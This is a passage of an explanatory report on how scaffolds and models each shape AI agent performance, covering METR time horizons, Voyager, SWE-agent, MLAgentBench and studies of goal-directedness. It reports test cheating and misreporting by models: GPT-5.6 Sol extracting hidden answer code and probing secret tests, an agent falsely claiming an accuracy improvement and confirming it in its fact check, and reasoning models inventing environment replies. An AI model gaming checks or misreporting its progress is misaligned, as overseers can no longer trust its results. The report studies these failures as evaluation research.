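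### METR's time horizons

METR's 50% time horizons cover more models and much longer tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. In January, METR (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The last row of the table comes from Lee's *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon | METR's confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
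| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |

The horizon grew about 91-fold from GPT-4 to Claude Opus 4.5, in less than three years. Even the low end of Opus 4.5's interval is about 25 times the high end of GPT-4's. Under the half-life formula, the chance of completing a one-hour task would rise from almost zero to about 88%.

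Nguyen and Fithian found that moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one takes much less improvement than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Kwa and colleagues attribute the longer horizons mainly to models being more reliable and adapting better to mistakes, along with better reasoning and tool use. Newer models can also do tasks that older ones could not do at all. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If its failures came only from random slips, far fewer tasks would have had the same result every time.

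### How much METR's scaffold changed

According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, METR ran most of its earlier models with one scaffold, which it modified slightly for o1-preview and o1. In a February note, METR (2026) describes this scaffold, called Modular, as very similar to ReAct's simple loop.

METR measured Opus 4.5 with the ReAct scaffold and very probably measured GPT-4 with Modular, so the model is nearly the only difference between the two measurements. GPT-5 ran on Triframe, which, like o1's scaffold, has the model propose and rate several actions before each step. Some of GPT-5's horizon may therefore be due to its scaffold.

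METR also changed the software it runs its tests on. When it reran its older tasks on the new system, GPT-4o's horizon fell from 9.2 to 6.0 minutes and o3's from 94 to 78, while Claude Sonnet 4.5's rose from 122 to 164. The largest change was a factor of about 1.5, far smaller than the 91-fold growth between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5.

However, METR doesn't use exactly the same settings for every model. It uses a small set of practice tasks to choose a scaffold for each one, and it fixes problems unrelated to the model's ability, while AutoGPT's users got no such adjustments.

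Newer models also had large token budgets. METR gave Opus 4.5 up to 8 million tokens per attempt, 1,000 times AutoGPT's default limit for a single GPT-4 call. At the 2023 price for GPT-4's prompts, that many tokens would have cost $240. A larger budget would have given GPT-4 more chances to recover, but GPT-4 often repeated failed actions and might have wasted much of the extra budget.

### Doubts about the longest horizons

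To find a model's limit, METR needs some tasks that the model can't do, and its suite was running out of them. David Rein of METR, quoted by Lee, warned that "when we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it". In January, the suite had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of these, and the times for the rest were estimates.

In May 2026, METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and, on the same day, a notice that values above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* puts the model at roughly 16 hours.

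Cheating made the next measurement even harder. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained details of the expected answer. In others, it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the secret tests. The estimated horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the cheating attempts. AutoGPT's problem was that nothing checked its work, but a strong model can also pass a check without completing the task as intended.

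The uncertainty affects individual horizons more than the overall trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty about how long people needed for each task. The doubling time of horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error in the human times could make each horizon 2.3 times longer or shorter, but that would not bring Opus 4.5's horizon close to GPT-4's.

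In November, METR published its next set of results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The exponential trend continued for some abilities, but models did worse on tasks that required judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

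AutoGPT's users mostly asked for open-ended work, such as doing market research or building a website. METR's original tasks have clear goals and automatic scoring, and the human completion times come from people new to the project. An agent with a 12-hour horizon therefore can't necessarily replace 12 hours of an experienced employee's work.

Results from real work are lower. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026 the company's agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI did not hold the scaffold constant, so better models may not account for all of the increase. Completion rates also varied with the type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

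### A loop of about 100 lines

The program mini-SWE-agent shows that a recent model needs little scaffold for some tasks. Its core is about 100 lines of Python, fewer than BabyAGI's 140. *Notes on mini-swe-agent* (Gulati, 2025) describes how the scaffold prompts the model for an action, runs it, returns the result, and repeats until the task is complete. The only tool is bash, which runs typed commands on a computer.

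The SWE-bench project uses this loop to compare models on 500 problems from real software projects, such as user-reported bugs. Every model gets the same loop and no other tools. The agent solved 74% of the problems with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to the package description of *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4, an older model.

These scores show that a recent model can do useful work without AutoGPT's criticism field, vector store or helper agents. But the problems and their solutions are public, so some may have appeared in the models' training data.

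The loop in mini-SWE-agent is simpler than AutoGPT's, but it gives the model better feedback. The model can run a program through bash and read the error message. AutoGPT could run Python files too, but its command for evaluating code only returned a language model's suggestions for improving the code. The scores don't show that AutoGPT would have worked with a newer model, because mini-SWE-agent also avoids some of AutoGPT's faults.

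### The original programs with a newer model

None of these tests ran the original AutoGPT or BabyAGI code with a recent model. A controlled rerun would have to keep the 2023 prompts, memory limits and tools, and change only the model. Some of its results are predictable from the code.

In the basic version of BabyAGI, a newer model might reply that it could not look up the weather, but the scaffold would still mark the task as completed. A better model might also write fewer unnecessary tasks. In LangChain's port, it could stop the list from growing by returning an empty reply, although it is prompted to create new tasks.

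A newer model would have more opportunity to improve results in AutoGPT. It could choose better searches, recognise that a page was a list of recipe links, and declare the task complete at the right time. But in an early version, the main loop would still cut each prompt to 4,000 tokens, even if the model accepted a million. A capable model might work around this by keeping notes in a file and reading them back, though this would take extra steps. Raising the limit would probably help more, but the rerun would then test a change to the scaffold as well as the model.

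### What training moved into the model

AutoGPT's prompt had to specify the command format, and the scaffold had to find the command in the model's text. In June 2023, OpenAI released versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that it had trained for *function calling*. A programmer sends the model a description of each available function, and the model can reply with a function's name and arguments in a structured form. The scaffold still runs the function.

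Function calling makes tasks less likely to fail because of a badly written command, as happened with Vicuna and in many of AgentBench's database runs. It doesn't ensure that the command is a good one, since AutoGPT's repeated searches for a recipe were all valid commands. Function calling also can't by itself explain mini-SWE-agent's high scores, because the version that Gulati examined extracted commands from ordinary text instead.

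*Reinforcement learning* goes further, because it trains a model on the results of its own attempts. Suppose a model tries to fix the same bug eight times, using tools over many steps. A program tests each result and gives it a score of 1 if the bug is gone and 0 if it isn't. If two attempts succeed, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, training then uses the difference between each score and the average:

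- each successful attempt: 1 − 0.25 = +0.75
- each failed attempt: 0 − 0.25 = −0.25

Training makes the model more likely to produce the text from its successful attempts and less likely to produce the text from its failed ones. If the model repeats a useless command until it runs out of steps, the attempt scores 0, so the model becomes less likely to repeat that command. Training also makes recovery from errors more likely, because the model sometimes succeeds after reading an error message and trying something else. This could be one reason why o1 repeated failed actions less often than GPT-4 in METR's tests.

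Unlike the written reflections of Reflexion, these lessons change the model's weights, so they last beyond a single task.

If all eight attempts fail, however, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing. This makes very long tasks hard to train on unless the model already succeeds occasionally or gets credit for partial progress. Because each score covers a whole attempt, training can also reinforce pointless steps in an attempt that succeeded.

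Reinforcement learning also depends on a reliable way to check results. Newsroom America reports that the method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where programs can check the answers, but is harder to apply when success is poorly defined or slow to confirm. A marketing plan, for example, is much harder to score than a bug fix, which may explain why recent models have improved less at the kind of work AutoGPT's users wanted.

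### A blurred line between model and scaffold

In 2023, AutoGPT's scaffold prompted the model to reason before acting, write a plan and criticise itself. Developers have since trained models to reason at length and recover from errors without such instructions. A recent model that succeeds in a 100-line loop has learned in training some of the behaviour that programmers once tried to produce with the scaffold.

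The same failure can have two correct explanations. Vicuna failed both because it could not write valid JSON and because the scaffold accepted nothing else. Developers could have made the scaffold more tolerant or trained the model to follow the format.

Some abilities are harder to move between the scaffold and the model. On ALFWorld, GPT-3.5 succeeded in only 7.5% of the games, even though Yang and colleagues' scaffold gave it a list of possible actions, examples, and fields for its reasoning and plan. And without a tool, BabyAGI could not have looked up today's weather, however much its model was trained.

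Training can also suit a model to a particular way of working, so the same scaffold may suit one model better than another. METR ran GPT-5 in Codex, OpenAI's own coding scaffold, on tasks with no human involved. At the end of many runs, the model still offered to do more work if the user wanted it. Such offers are helpful in a conversation, and METR suspects that working without a user may have been unfamiliar to the model.

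Older models may not work in a current scaffold. METR says it re-estimated only some horizons in January 2026 partly because GPT-3.5 and its predecessors would have needed significant changes to the code that handles tool calls. Many early AutoGPT runs used GPT-3.5, so comparing them directly with a current agent would require changing the scaffold as well as the model.

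## The same model with different scaffolds

The reverse experiment keeps the model and replaces the scaffold, so any change in the score comes from the scaffold. A better scaffold may raise the score because it lets the model use abilities it already had, or because it contains knowledge about the task that the model lacked.

### AutoGPT's method in Minecraft

In *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023), GPT-4 played Minecraft, a computer game in which players gather materials and make tools. GPT-4, which could not see the screen, wrote short programs to control the game character. The scaffold ran them and returned the results.

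The scaffold, also called Voyager, adds three parts to this loop:

- **Automatic curriculum:** a GPT-4 call proposes the next task, based on the character's situation and the tasks it has completed or failed.
- **Self-check:** after a program has run, another GPT-4 call judges whether the task is complete. If it isn't, GPT-4 revises the program, and after four rounds the scaffold asks for a different task.
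- **Skill library:** the scaffold saves each successful program in a vector store and later shows GPT-4 the five most relevant ones.

AutoGPT could not play Minecraft, so Wang and colleagues wrote their own version for the game. GPT-4 split the goal of getting as many items as possible into subgoals and wrote a program for each, using the state of the game and any error messages. If a program ran without an error, the scaffold counted the subgoal as completed, even if the character had obtained nothing. After three subgoals in a row without a new item, GPT-4 made a new plan. This version copied AutoGPT's general method, so the faults in the original memory code probably did not affect the results.

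The researchers also adapted ReAct and Reflexion to the game. They ran each agent three times, for up to 160 rounds of prompting. The table shows the average number of different items each agent obtained and the average round in which it first made each kind of tool.

| Scaffold around GPT-4 | Items | Wooden tool | Iron tool | Diamond tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReAct | 3 | never | never | never |
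| Reflexion | 5 | never | never | never |
| AutoGPT version | about 19 | round 92 | round 135 | never |
| Voyager | 63 | round 6 | round 21 | round 102, in one run of three |

With the same model, the number of items varied by a factor of about 20 across scaffolds. The AutoGPT version did much better than ReAct and Reflexion, which struggled to turn a vague goal into actions. Splitting the goal into subgoals probably helped AutoGPT.

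### What the self-check added

In a second test, the agents started in a new world with no belongings and had to make four items, including a compass, within 50 rounds each. They had three attempts at each item. GPT-4 split the task into subgoals for both Voyager and the AutoGPT version, so the automatic curriculum no longer gave Voyager an advantage.

| Agent | Successes in 12 attempts |
|---|---|
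| AutoGPT version | 0 |
| AutoGPT version with Voyager's skill library | 4 |
| Voyager without its skill library | 11 |
| Voyager | 12 |

The skill library helped the AutoGPT version, but Voyager succeeded almost as often without it in this test. Of the differences Wang and colleagues list between the AutoGPT version and Voyager without its library, only the self-check remained here. The self-check therefore probably accounts for most of the gap between 0 and 11, though the prompts may have differed in other ways.

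The main test supports this. Removing the self-check from Voyager cut the number of items by 73%, to about 17, close to the AutoGPT version's 19. Without the skill library, progress levelled off late in the run. Replacing the curriculum with a random choice of items cut the total by 93%, but that was a harsh comparison, because the random choice could be a diamond sword before the character had any wood.

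GPT-4 was a poor judge of its own answers in the experiments on self-correction, but it succeeded as a checker in Minecraft because Voyager asks it to check after the program has run and includes the character's inventory in the prompt. If the task was to mine three logs and the inventory lists two oak and two spruce logs, the model only has to add them up. In AutoGPT, the model filled in the criticism field before it saw the result, and it had no such list to work from.

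The model still mattered a great deal. When GPT-3.5 wrote the programs, Voyager obtained about 11 items, fewer than the AutoGPT version obtained with GPT-4, even though GPT-4 still chose Voyager's tasks and checked the results.

### AutoGPT as a rival's baseline

Researchers who present a new scaffold have an interest in showing that it beats the old ones. They also know their own program better and have usually adjusted it to the test, so a rival scaffold may do badly even if nobody intends it to. Wang and colleagues wrote both their own scaffold and the version of AutoGPT they compared it with, and the same problem affects two other tests of AutoGPT.

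*MLAgentBench* (Huang, Vora and colleagues, 2023) tests agents on 13 machine-learning tasks, such as improving a program that classifies images. An agent could edit files and run code, and it succeeded if it improved on the starting program's result by at least 10%. A 2024 revision compares three scaffolds using two models. Each combination made 104 attempts, eight at each task.

| Scaffold | Successes with GPT-4 Turbo | Successes with Claude 3 Opus |
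|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own agent | 27 (26.0%) | 39 (37.5%) |
| AutoGPT | 3 (2.9%) | 14 (13.5%) |
| LangChain's ReAct agent | 1 (1.0%) | 35 (33.7%) |

With GPT-4 Turbo, Huang and colleagues' agent succeeded nine times as often as AutoGPT. But the effect of a scaffold depended heavily on the model. LangChain's agent was the worst of the three with GPT-4 Turbo and nearly the best with Claude. The researchers think its simplicity helped, because it did not break the submission format by trying to change it. AutoGPT had more complicated tools, including a Google search that these tasks hardly needed. It could still do well on an easy task, succeeding with Claude in all eight attempts at a beginners' competition.

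According to the paper, LangChain's agent was similar to the researchers' own but had no fields for a research plan or a fact check. The researchers included the fact check to catch hallucinated progress, since early versions of their agent often claimed an improvement after editing a program they had never run. The plan and fact check may have helped GPT-4 Turbo much more than Claude, but they were not reliable. In one run, an early Claude model reported that its accuracy of 26.35% improved on a baseline of 51.80%, and confirmed the claim in its fact check.

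The researchers' agent also had to write a reflection on what the last result meant and what had caused any error. AutoGPT's format did not require this.

Wu, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *AutoGen*, tested AutoGPT in its standard form, with GPT-4 and the purpose "solve math problems". AutoGen is a toolkit for building agents that exchange messages. In its basic arrangement, one agent writes code, and another runs it and sends back the output. Both programs had three attempts at each of two hard problems. AutoGen succeeded in five of its six attempts, and AutoGPT in none.

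AutoGPT failed every time because GPT-4 wrote code that calculated a result but didn't print it, so the model never received the answer. GPT-4 could have added a print command, and the scaffold could have returned a message that the code had run without printing anything. AutoGPT's score is therefore almost no evidence of GPT-4's ability in mathematics. Because of the printing fault, Wu and colleagues left AutoGPT out of their larger test, in which AutoGen solved 69% of 5,000 problems and GPT-4 alone solved 55%.

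The same researchers briefly tried BabyAGI, which they classify as unable to run code, and judged it unsuitable for mathematics without changes.

The researchers' stake in the outcome can't explain all of AutoGPT's poor results. AutoGPT also did badly on GAIA, even though one of the researchers there worked at AutoGPT, and the same GPT-4 scored higher with plugins chosen by a person. But the exact size of each gap is unreliable, because nobody made a comparable effort to improve AutoGPT's results.

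### New commands for an unchanged GPT-4

A fairer way to measure a scaffold's effect is to change one part at a time. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) did this with GPT-4 Turbo on 300 reported bugs from real software projects. The model fixed 33 bugs (11.0%) when it typed commands into an ordinary Linux shell, the text interface that programmers use. It fixed 54 (18.0%) with commands and messages that the researchers had designed for it.

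The paper's summary gives the improvement as 10.7 percentage points, measured against a shell version that scored 7.3% and had no worked example in its prompt. In the fairer comparison, where both versions had an example, the improvement was 7 points.

SWE-agent changed what the model could do and what it received in return:

- A file viewer showed 100 lines at a time, with line numbers.
- One command replaced a range of lines, and the scaffold then displayed the new version.
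- A search returned a short list of matches. If there were more than 50, the scaffold asked for a narrower search.
- A program checked each edit for errors such as a missing bracket. It discarded a faulty edit, explained the error and asked the model to try again.
- If a command produced no output, the scaffold returned a message that it had run successfully.

The last message would have been useful to AutoGPT in the mathematics test, where GPT-4 forgot to print the answer and got back an empty result with no hint of the mistake.

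Yang and colleagues then removed or replaced individual parts.

| Change to SWE-agent | Bugs fixed |
|---|---|
| None | 18.0% |
| No worked example | 16.3% |
| No special search commands | 15.7% |
| No error check on edits | 15.0% |
| Full history in the prompt | 15.0% |
| Viewer showing 30 lines | 14.3% |
| Viewer showing the whole file | 12.7% |
| Search results shown one at a time | 12.0% |
| No editing command | 10.3% |

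A difference of three points is only nine bugs, so the smaller effects could be due to chance. The editing command clearly mattered, because without it the agent did slightly worse than the version with an ordinary shell, even though it still had SWE-agent's other features. The parts therefore depended on one another, and their separate effects don't add up to the total.

A poorly chosen command could be worse than none. When the scaffold showed search results one at a time, the model tended to go through every match and use up its budget or context window, and it did worse than with no special search command. SWE-agent normally kept the last five command outputs in full and shortened each older one to a single line, which worked better than including the full history. AutoGPT, by contrast, removed old messages entirely.

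The error check addressed one source of loops, in which a model introduced a mistake such as wrong indentation and then edited the same lines over and over. Even with the check, 51.7% of runs on the full set of 2,294 bugs had at least one failed edit. Attempts to edit eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% of the time once the first try had failed. This drop resembles the self-conditioning found in the addition tests, though it would also occur if the edits that failed at first were harder.

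The improved scaffold still left 82% of the 300 bugs unfixed. Yang and colleagues had GPT-4o sort these failures by cause, and it attributed 52.0% to wrong or overly narrow solutions and 23.4% to a series of failed edits. Its labels matched the researchers' own in 87% of a sample. Better editing commands might help in some of the cases with failed edits, but a model that can edit files easily can still misunderstand the bug.

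SWE-agent's designers tuned it on a separate set of problems but did not tune the plain shell. They too had an interest in the result, so the comparison may favor SWE-agent. The tests of individual parts are more convincing because they show which parts produced the improvement.

### Do scaffolds matter as much for current models?

Gemini 3 Pro scored 74% with mini-SWE-agent, which has only a shell. That score isn't directly comparable with SWE-agent's because it came from a different set of bugs, but a special editor evidently matters less for a recent model than it did for GPT-4 Turbo.

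METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) tested this more directly. Claude Code and Codex are commercial coding agents that Anthropic and OpenAI have optimised for their own models, and they use far more detailed prompts than METR's general-purpose scaffolds. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in both Claude Code and its own ReAct scaffold, and GPT-5 in both Codex and its own Triframe scaffold.

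METR compared the scaffolds using a bootstrap, a method that repeatedly resamples the results at random and recalculates the time horizon. Claude Code outperformed ReAct in 50.7% of these samples, and Codex outperformed Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR's earlier tests with other models had also found no major advantage for the commercial agents.

METR raised Claude Code's token limit from 8 million to 32 million to see whether it needed more tokens, and the preliminary horizon barely changed. The commercial agents may still have been at a disadvantage without a user to check in on the work. METR also ran Codex with GPT-5 instead of GPT-5-Codex, the version trained for that scaffold, though it doubted that switching to GPT-5-Codex would more than double the horizon. In the forum thread *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, one commenter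 claimed a general consensus that GPT models do better in Codex, and another replied that METR had found no significant difference.

A detailed scaffold can also introduce new mistakes. In one run, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code made a four-step plan and found only at the last step that its solution was poor, but submitted it anyway. METR suspects that the model had a strong tendency to tick off items on a list and avoided reopening them. Unlike BabyAGI, Opus 4.5 could have gone back to a finished step.

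A test on general questions found much larger effects. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five recent models in three scaffolds on 139 questions from GAIA's first two levels, with three attempts at each question. One scaffold was a ReAct loop, another divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third wrote a complete plan before using any tools.

On Level 2, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy was 28 percentage points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, ReAct. For GPT-5.5, the difference was only 6 points. Among the three Claude models on Level 2, the strongest gained the most from the more structured scaffolds, although Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

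The 28-point difference calls for some caution. Starace left out runs that failed because of a software defect, most of which used the two structured scaffolds. Counting those runs as wrong answers halves the difference to 14 points. The ReAct loop also gave the model a web browser to operate, while the other two scaffolds gave it direct web search and a text editor. Tools are part of the scaffold, so the difference is still a scaffold effect, but planning and rating may not have caused it. Starace also turned off the models' extended reasoning, which might otherwise have done some of the planning.

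METR's and Starace's findings are compatible. METR compared mature scaffolds that all gave the model a good way to act and see the results, and further refinement made little difference. Starace's scaffolds differed in a more basic way, which was how the model searched the web. AutoGPT differed from a good scaffold in even more basic ways, so METR's result is no reason to think a current model would work equally well in AutoGPT.

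### Knowledge inside the scaffold

A higher score with a new scaffold doesn't always mean the model had the ability all along. In the extreme case, a programmer could put a test's answers into the prompt, and almost any model would pass. Real scaffolds rarely go that far, but many contain knowledge about the task.

Voyager's self-check prompt includes the facts that mining iron ore yields an item called raw iron and that rotten flesh in the inventory means the character has killed a zombie. GPT-4 may have learned both facts in training, but the experiment can't show that it would have used them unprompted. Wang and colleagues also gave it ready-made functions for jobs such as mining and crafting. Without this help, an agent using the same model would have had more to work out.

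On ALFWorld's household tasks, AutoGen's two basic agents sometimes got stuck in loops because they failed to use simple facts about the physical world. Wu and colleagues added a third agent that stepped in when errors began to repeat, with reminders such as "You must find and take the object before you can examine it". Performance rose by 15% on average. The reminders may have prompted the model to use a fact it had already learned, or supplied a rule it had failed to infer. Either way, a person had recognised what was missing and written it down beforehand, and an agent facing an unfamiliar task may not have such help.

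Some additions to a scaffold contain much less of the solution. SWE-agent's error check could flag a missing bracket for GPT-4 Turbo, but it gave no information about the bug the model was trying to fix. Similarly, a message saying that a program printed nothing contains none of the mathematics needed to solve a problem. A model's success with this kind of help is much better evidence that the old scaffold was limiting it.

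Running a weaker model in the same scaffold partly tests whether the scaffold supplied everything important. If it did, the weaker model should do almost as well. In Voyager, GPT-3.5 obtained far fewer items than GPT-4, so the Minecraft knowledge built into the scaffold can't by itself account for GPT-4's results.

Researchers can also test the scaffold on tasks its designers did not have in mind. Voyager's skills worked in a new Minecraft world, but the rules of the game were the same, so that test can't show whether Voyager's method would help with building a website or writing a marketing plan.

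Worked examples are the hardest kind of help to classify. Adding one example to the prompt raised GPT-4 Turbo's score in the plain shell from 7.3% to 11.0%. The example may have given the model a new method for fixing bugs, or it may only have shown how to use the shell for a method the model already had.

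## What the failures imply about agency

If a new scaffold raises a model's score without supplying the answers, the model had abilities that its earlier runs did not reveal. The higher score leaves open whether the model was pursuing a goal, which was much of what people argued about in 2023. They used the word "agency" for three separate matters:

- *Ability*: can the system complete long tasks?
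- *Use*: does it apply the abilities it has towards the goal?
- *Location*: is the goal in the model's weights, in the prompt or in the scaffold?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI lacked ability, at least as complete systems. Their failures are much weaker evidence about use and location.

### What a failed run leaves open

An agent answers a question correctly only if it has the ability to do so and uses it. If *a* is the share of questions within its ability and *u* is the share of those on which it uses that ability, its success rate is *a* × *u*.

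AutoGPT answered 22 of GAIA's 466 questions, or 4.7%. It may have been able to answer only those 22 and used its full ability throughout (*u* = 1), or it may have been able to answer half of the questions (*a* = 0.5) and used that ability on only about 9% of that half. Repeating the test would make the 4.7% more precise but would not separate *a* from *u*.

It is hard to tell from the logs why an agent failed. In the recipe run, AutoGPT searched the same site again instead of opening a link. The model may not have recognised the page as a list of links, or it may have recognised the links and still not opened one. Early stopping is also ambiguous, because a model may stop when it cannot generate another useful step or because its training favoured short answers. AutoGPT's instruction to use few steps gave the model another reason to stop early, and a model that skipped a second check because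 of that rule was following its instructions.

AutoGPT's goal is easier to locate, though the evidence comes from the code, which copied the user's goal into every prompt, and not from the failures. One user gave the program the goal of destroying humanity and called the result ChaosGPT. *On AutoGPT* (Mowshowitz, 2023) cites this episode as proof that people will give an agent any instruction at all. The same program looked for recipes or planned human extinction depending on a few lines of text.

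OpenAI had trained the model to follow instructions in general, and that tendency was stored in the weights. The scaffold kept the model working toward a particular goal by repeating the goal in every call, and in BabyAGI the task list also helped determine what the model did next.

A researcher could check this by replacing the goal halfway through a run. If the next commands serve the new goal, the prompt determined them. If the agent keeps working on the old goal, that must be due to its history or its weights. Both results occurred in the stock market experiments on goal drift.

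### Measuring use separately from ability

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to estimate *use* on its own. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. Their score compares three average results on a task:

goal-directedness = (*R* − *R*₀) / (*R*\* − *R*₀)

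Here *R* is what the model achieved, *R*₀ is what random actions achieve, and *R*\* is what the model would achieve if it made full use of its abilities. A score of 1 means full use, and 0 means no better than chance.

The tasks involved stacking up to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. With five blocks to choose from, a random pair is 15 cm high on average and the best pair 17.5 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough that it could average 17.3 cm, but it averages only 16.5. Its score is (16.5 − 15) / (17.3 − 15), or 0.65. A second model that measures badly, and could average at most 16.5 cm, would score 1 for the same average height.

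*R*\* is difficult to find because nobody can observe it directly. Everitt and colleagues broke each task into smaller ones and tested the model on those separately.

| Task | What the model had to do | Abilities tested separately |
|---|---|---|
| Information gathering | Find the two tallest blocks with an imprecise measuring tool and stack them | Estimating a block's height |
| Cognitive effort | Divide blocks of known height into two towers as equal as possible, in words only | Thinking of arrangements, working out their heights, choosing the best |
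| Plan and execute | Make the same division and build the towers | The same three, and building a given arrangement |
| Combined | Measure the blocks, then divide and build | All of these |

For the tallest tower, they recorded the errors a model made when it only had to estimate one block's height. They then simulated 10,000 choices by adding errors of that size to the true heights and picking the two blocks that seemed tallest. *R*\* was the average height of those towers. They also made the two building tasks harder by giving each action a 20% chance of turning into a random one and each reply from the environment a 20% chance of including an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia.

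The eight models came from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and included later versions of AutoGPT's two models, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo. Each model ran 30 times on every task with three, four or five blocks.

No model made full use of its abilities on the tasks that required measuring, although Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came close. The most common problem was that models took too few measurements. A single reading of a 10 cm block was typically off by about 1 cm, and averaging nine readings cut that error to a third. Every model took clearly fewer readings per block when measuring was only the first step of a larger task.

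In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and got 10.17, 10.29 and 11.32 cm for three of them, all above the maximum height. It wrote that it should probably measure each block several times, but that "for now, I'll proceed", and then built poor towers. It had already shown that it could take repeated measurements. The failure would have looked like a lack of ability to anyone who saw only a log of the finished towers.

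No model was perfect on the building task without measuring, but Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored very high because they built about as well as their separate tests predicted. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o scored lower because they built almost perfectly when building was the whole task, but no better than the other models when they also had to plan.

The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks. Except for the Gemini models, this order also largely matched how readily they rebuilt a tower that kept falling down. This suggests that the score reflects a lasting property of each model rather than the specifics of one task. Gemini 2.0 Flash built better towers when told to "really go for it" and worse ones when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of using its full abilities.

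### How far the measurement reaches

A model can still score low because it lacks ability, if it fails to see how the pieces of a task fit together. Everitt and colleagues read the logs and found that the models nearly always had the right approach, though all of them needed a hint that their first idea for an arrangement might not be the best. They also found that longer prompts did not explain the drop in measuring.

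The scores exclude runs that had not finished after about 100 steps, mostly from smaller models. AutoGPT was notorious for such runs, so the scores may overstate the ability of the models it used. Models trained to reason at length were also excluded, because they often made up the environment's replies, another case of hallucinated progress.

The score also measures only how strongly a model pursues the goal in the prompt. Developers train models to be brief and to finish promptly, so a model that stops measuring early may be serving that aim very well. Everitt and colleagues compare this to people, who weigh any task against saving energy. A model that uses little of its ability on the user's goal may therefore be strongly pursuing a different one.

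Nobody has run this test on AutoGPT or BabyAGI. The models tested had no memory system, task list or helper agents, so the results show that models in this family left abilities unused even without those parts. The results don't measure how much the two scaffolds added to the problem.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) also argues that consistent failure may reflect limited capability rather than the absence of a goal. It reports that an agent coped well when its surroundings changed in ways that left the task equally hard, but irrelevant features that resembled a goal threw it off. The study also used probes, small programs trained to read information from a network's internal activity, to test whether the model represented facts relevant to its goal. Such a probe can find the goal inside the model during a run, but this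 doesn't show that the goal would survive a change of prompt, because a model that has just read the goal in its prompt must represent it somehow.

### Agency as an optional product

Eric Drexler had an answer to the question of location before AutoGPT existed. His report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), proposed thinking of advanced AI as a growing collection of services rather than as a single mind with goals. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines such a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time.

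Drexler's main example is a translation system, which takes in one text and returns another. Deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering would improve its translations, but the system would still need no aim beyond translating the current text. Engineers can combine simple services into complex ones and use some of them to coordinate the rest. They can also build an agent this way, but its agency is then a design choice and does not come automatically with intelligence. In a talk at the EA Global conference, Drexler said that agents "are not central, they are products".

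BabyAGI fits this description well, since its three "agents" were only bounded requests to one model. The model could write six tasks about ending world hunger without wanting to end it.

Drexler's report predates these programs, but it implies a different remedy for each explanation of their failures. If the model was at fault, at least one service was poor, and replacing it should help. This worked in Blocksworld, where GPT-4 solved far more problems once a planning program checked its plans. If the scaffold was at fault, better coordination of the same services should help, as it did in Minecraft and in SWE-agent.

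Both predictions came true, but this is weak evidence for the account, because improvement would fit it either way. Drexler's more specific claim in the report, that broad capabilities are best built by composing well-focused ones, has done worse. Developers have since trained single general models on whole tasks, and a recent model in a 100-line loop fixes most of the bugs in a standard test. Much of the coordination that Drexler expected between components now happens inside the model's weights. This doesn't refute the report, which allows for training by reward and for agents that focus on a task.

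He also expected people to have little incentive to build agents that improve themselves without limit, because services could supply the same value more safely. AutoGPT was not such an agent, but its sample prompt included the open-ended goal of increasing net worth, even though a bounded task would have been far more likely to work at the time. Mowshowitz thought the commercial appeal of real agents was overwhelming, and wrote that people had shown no willingness to hold back from building them.

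### A rough version of a workable design

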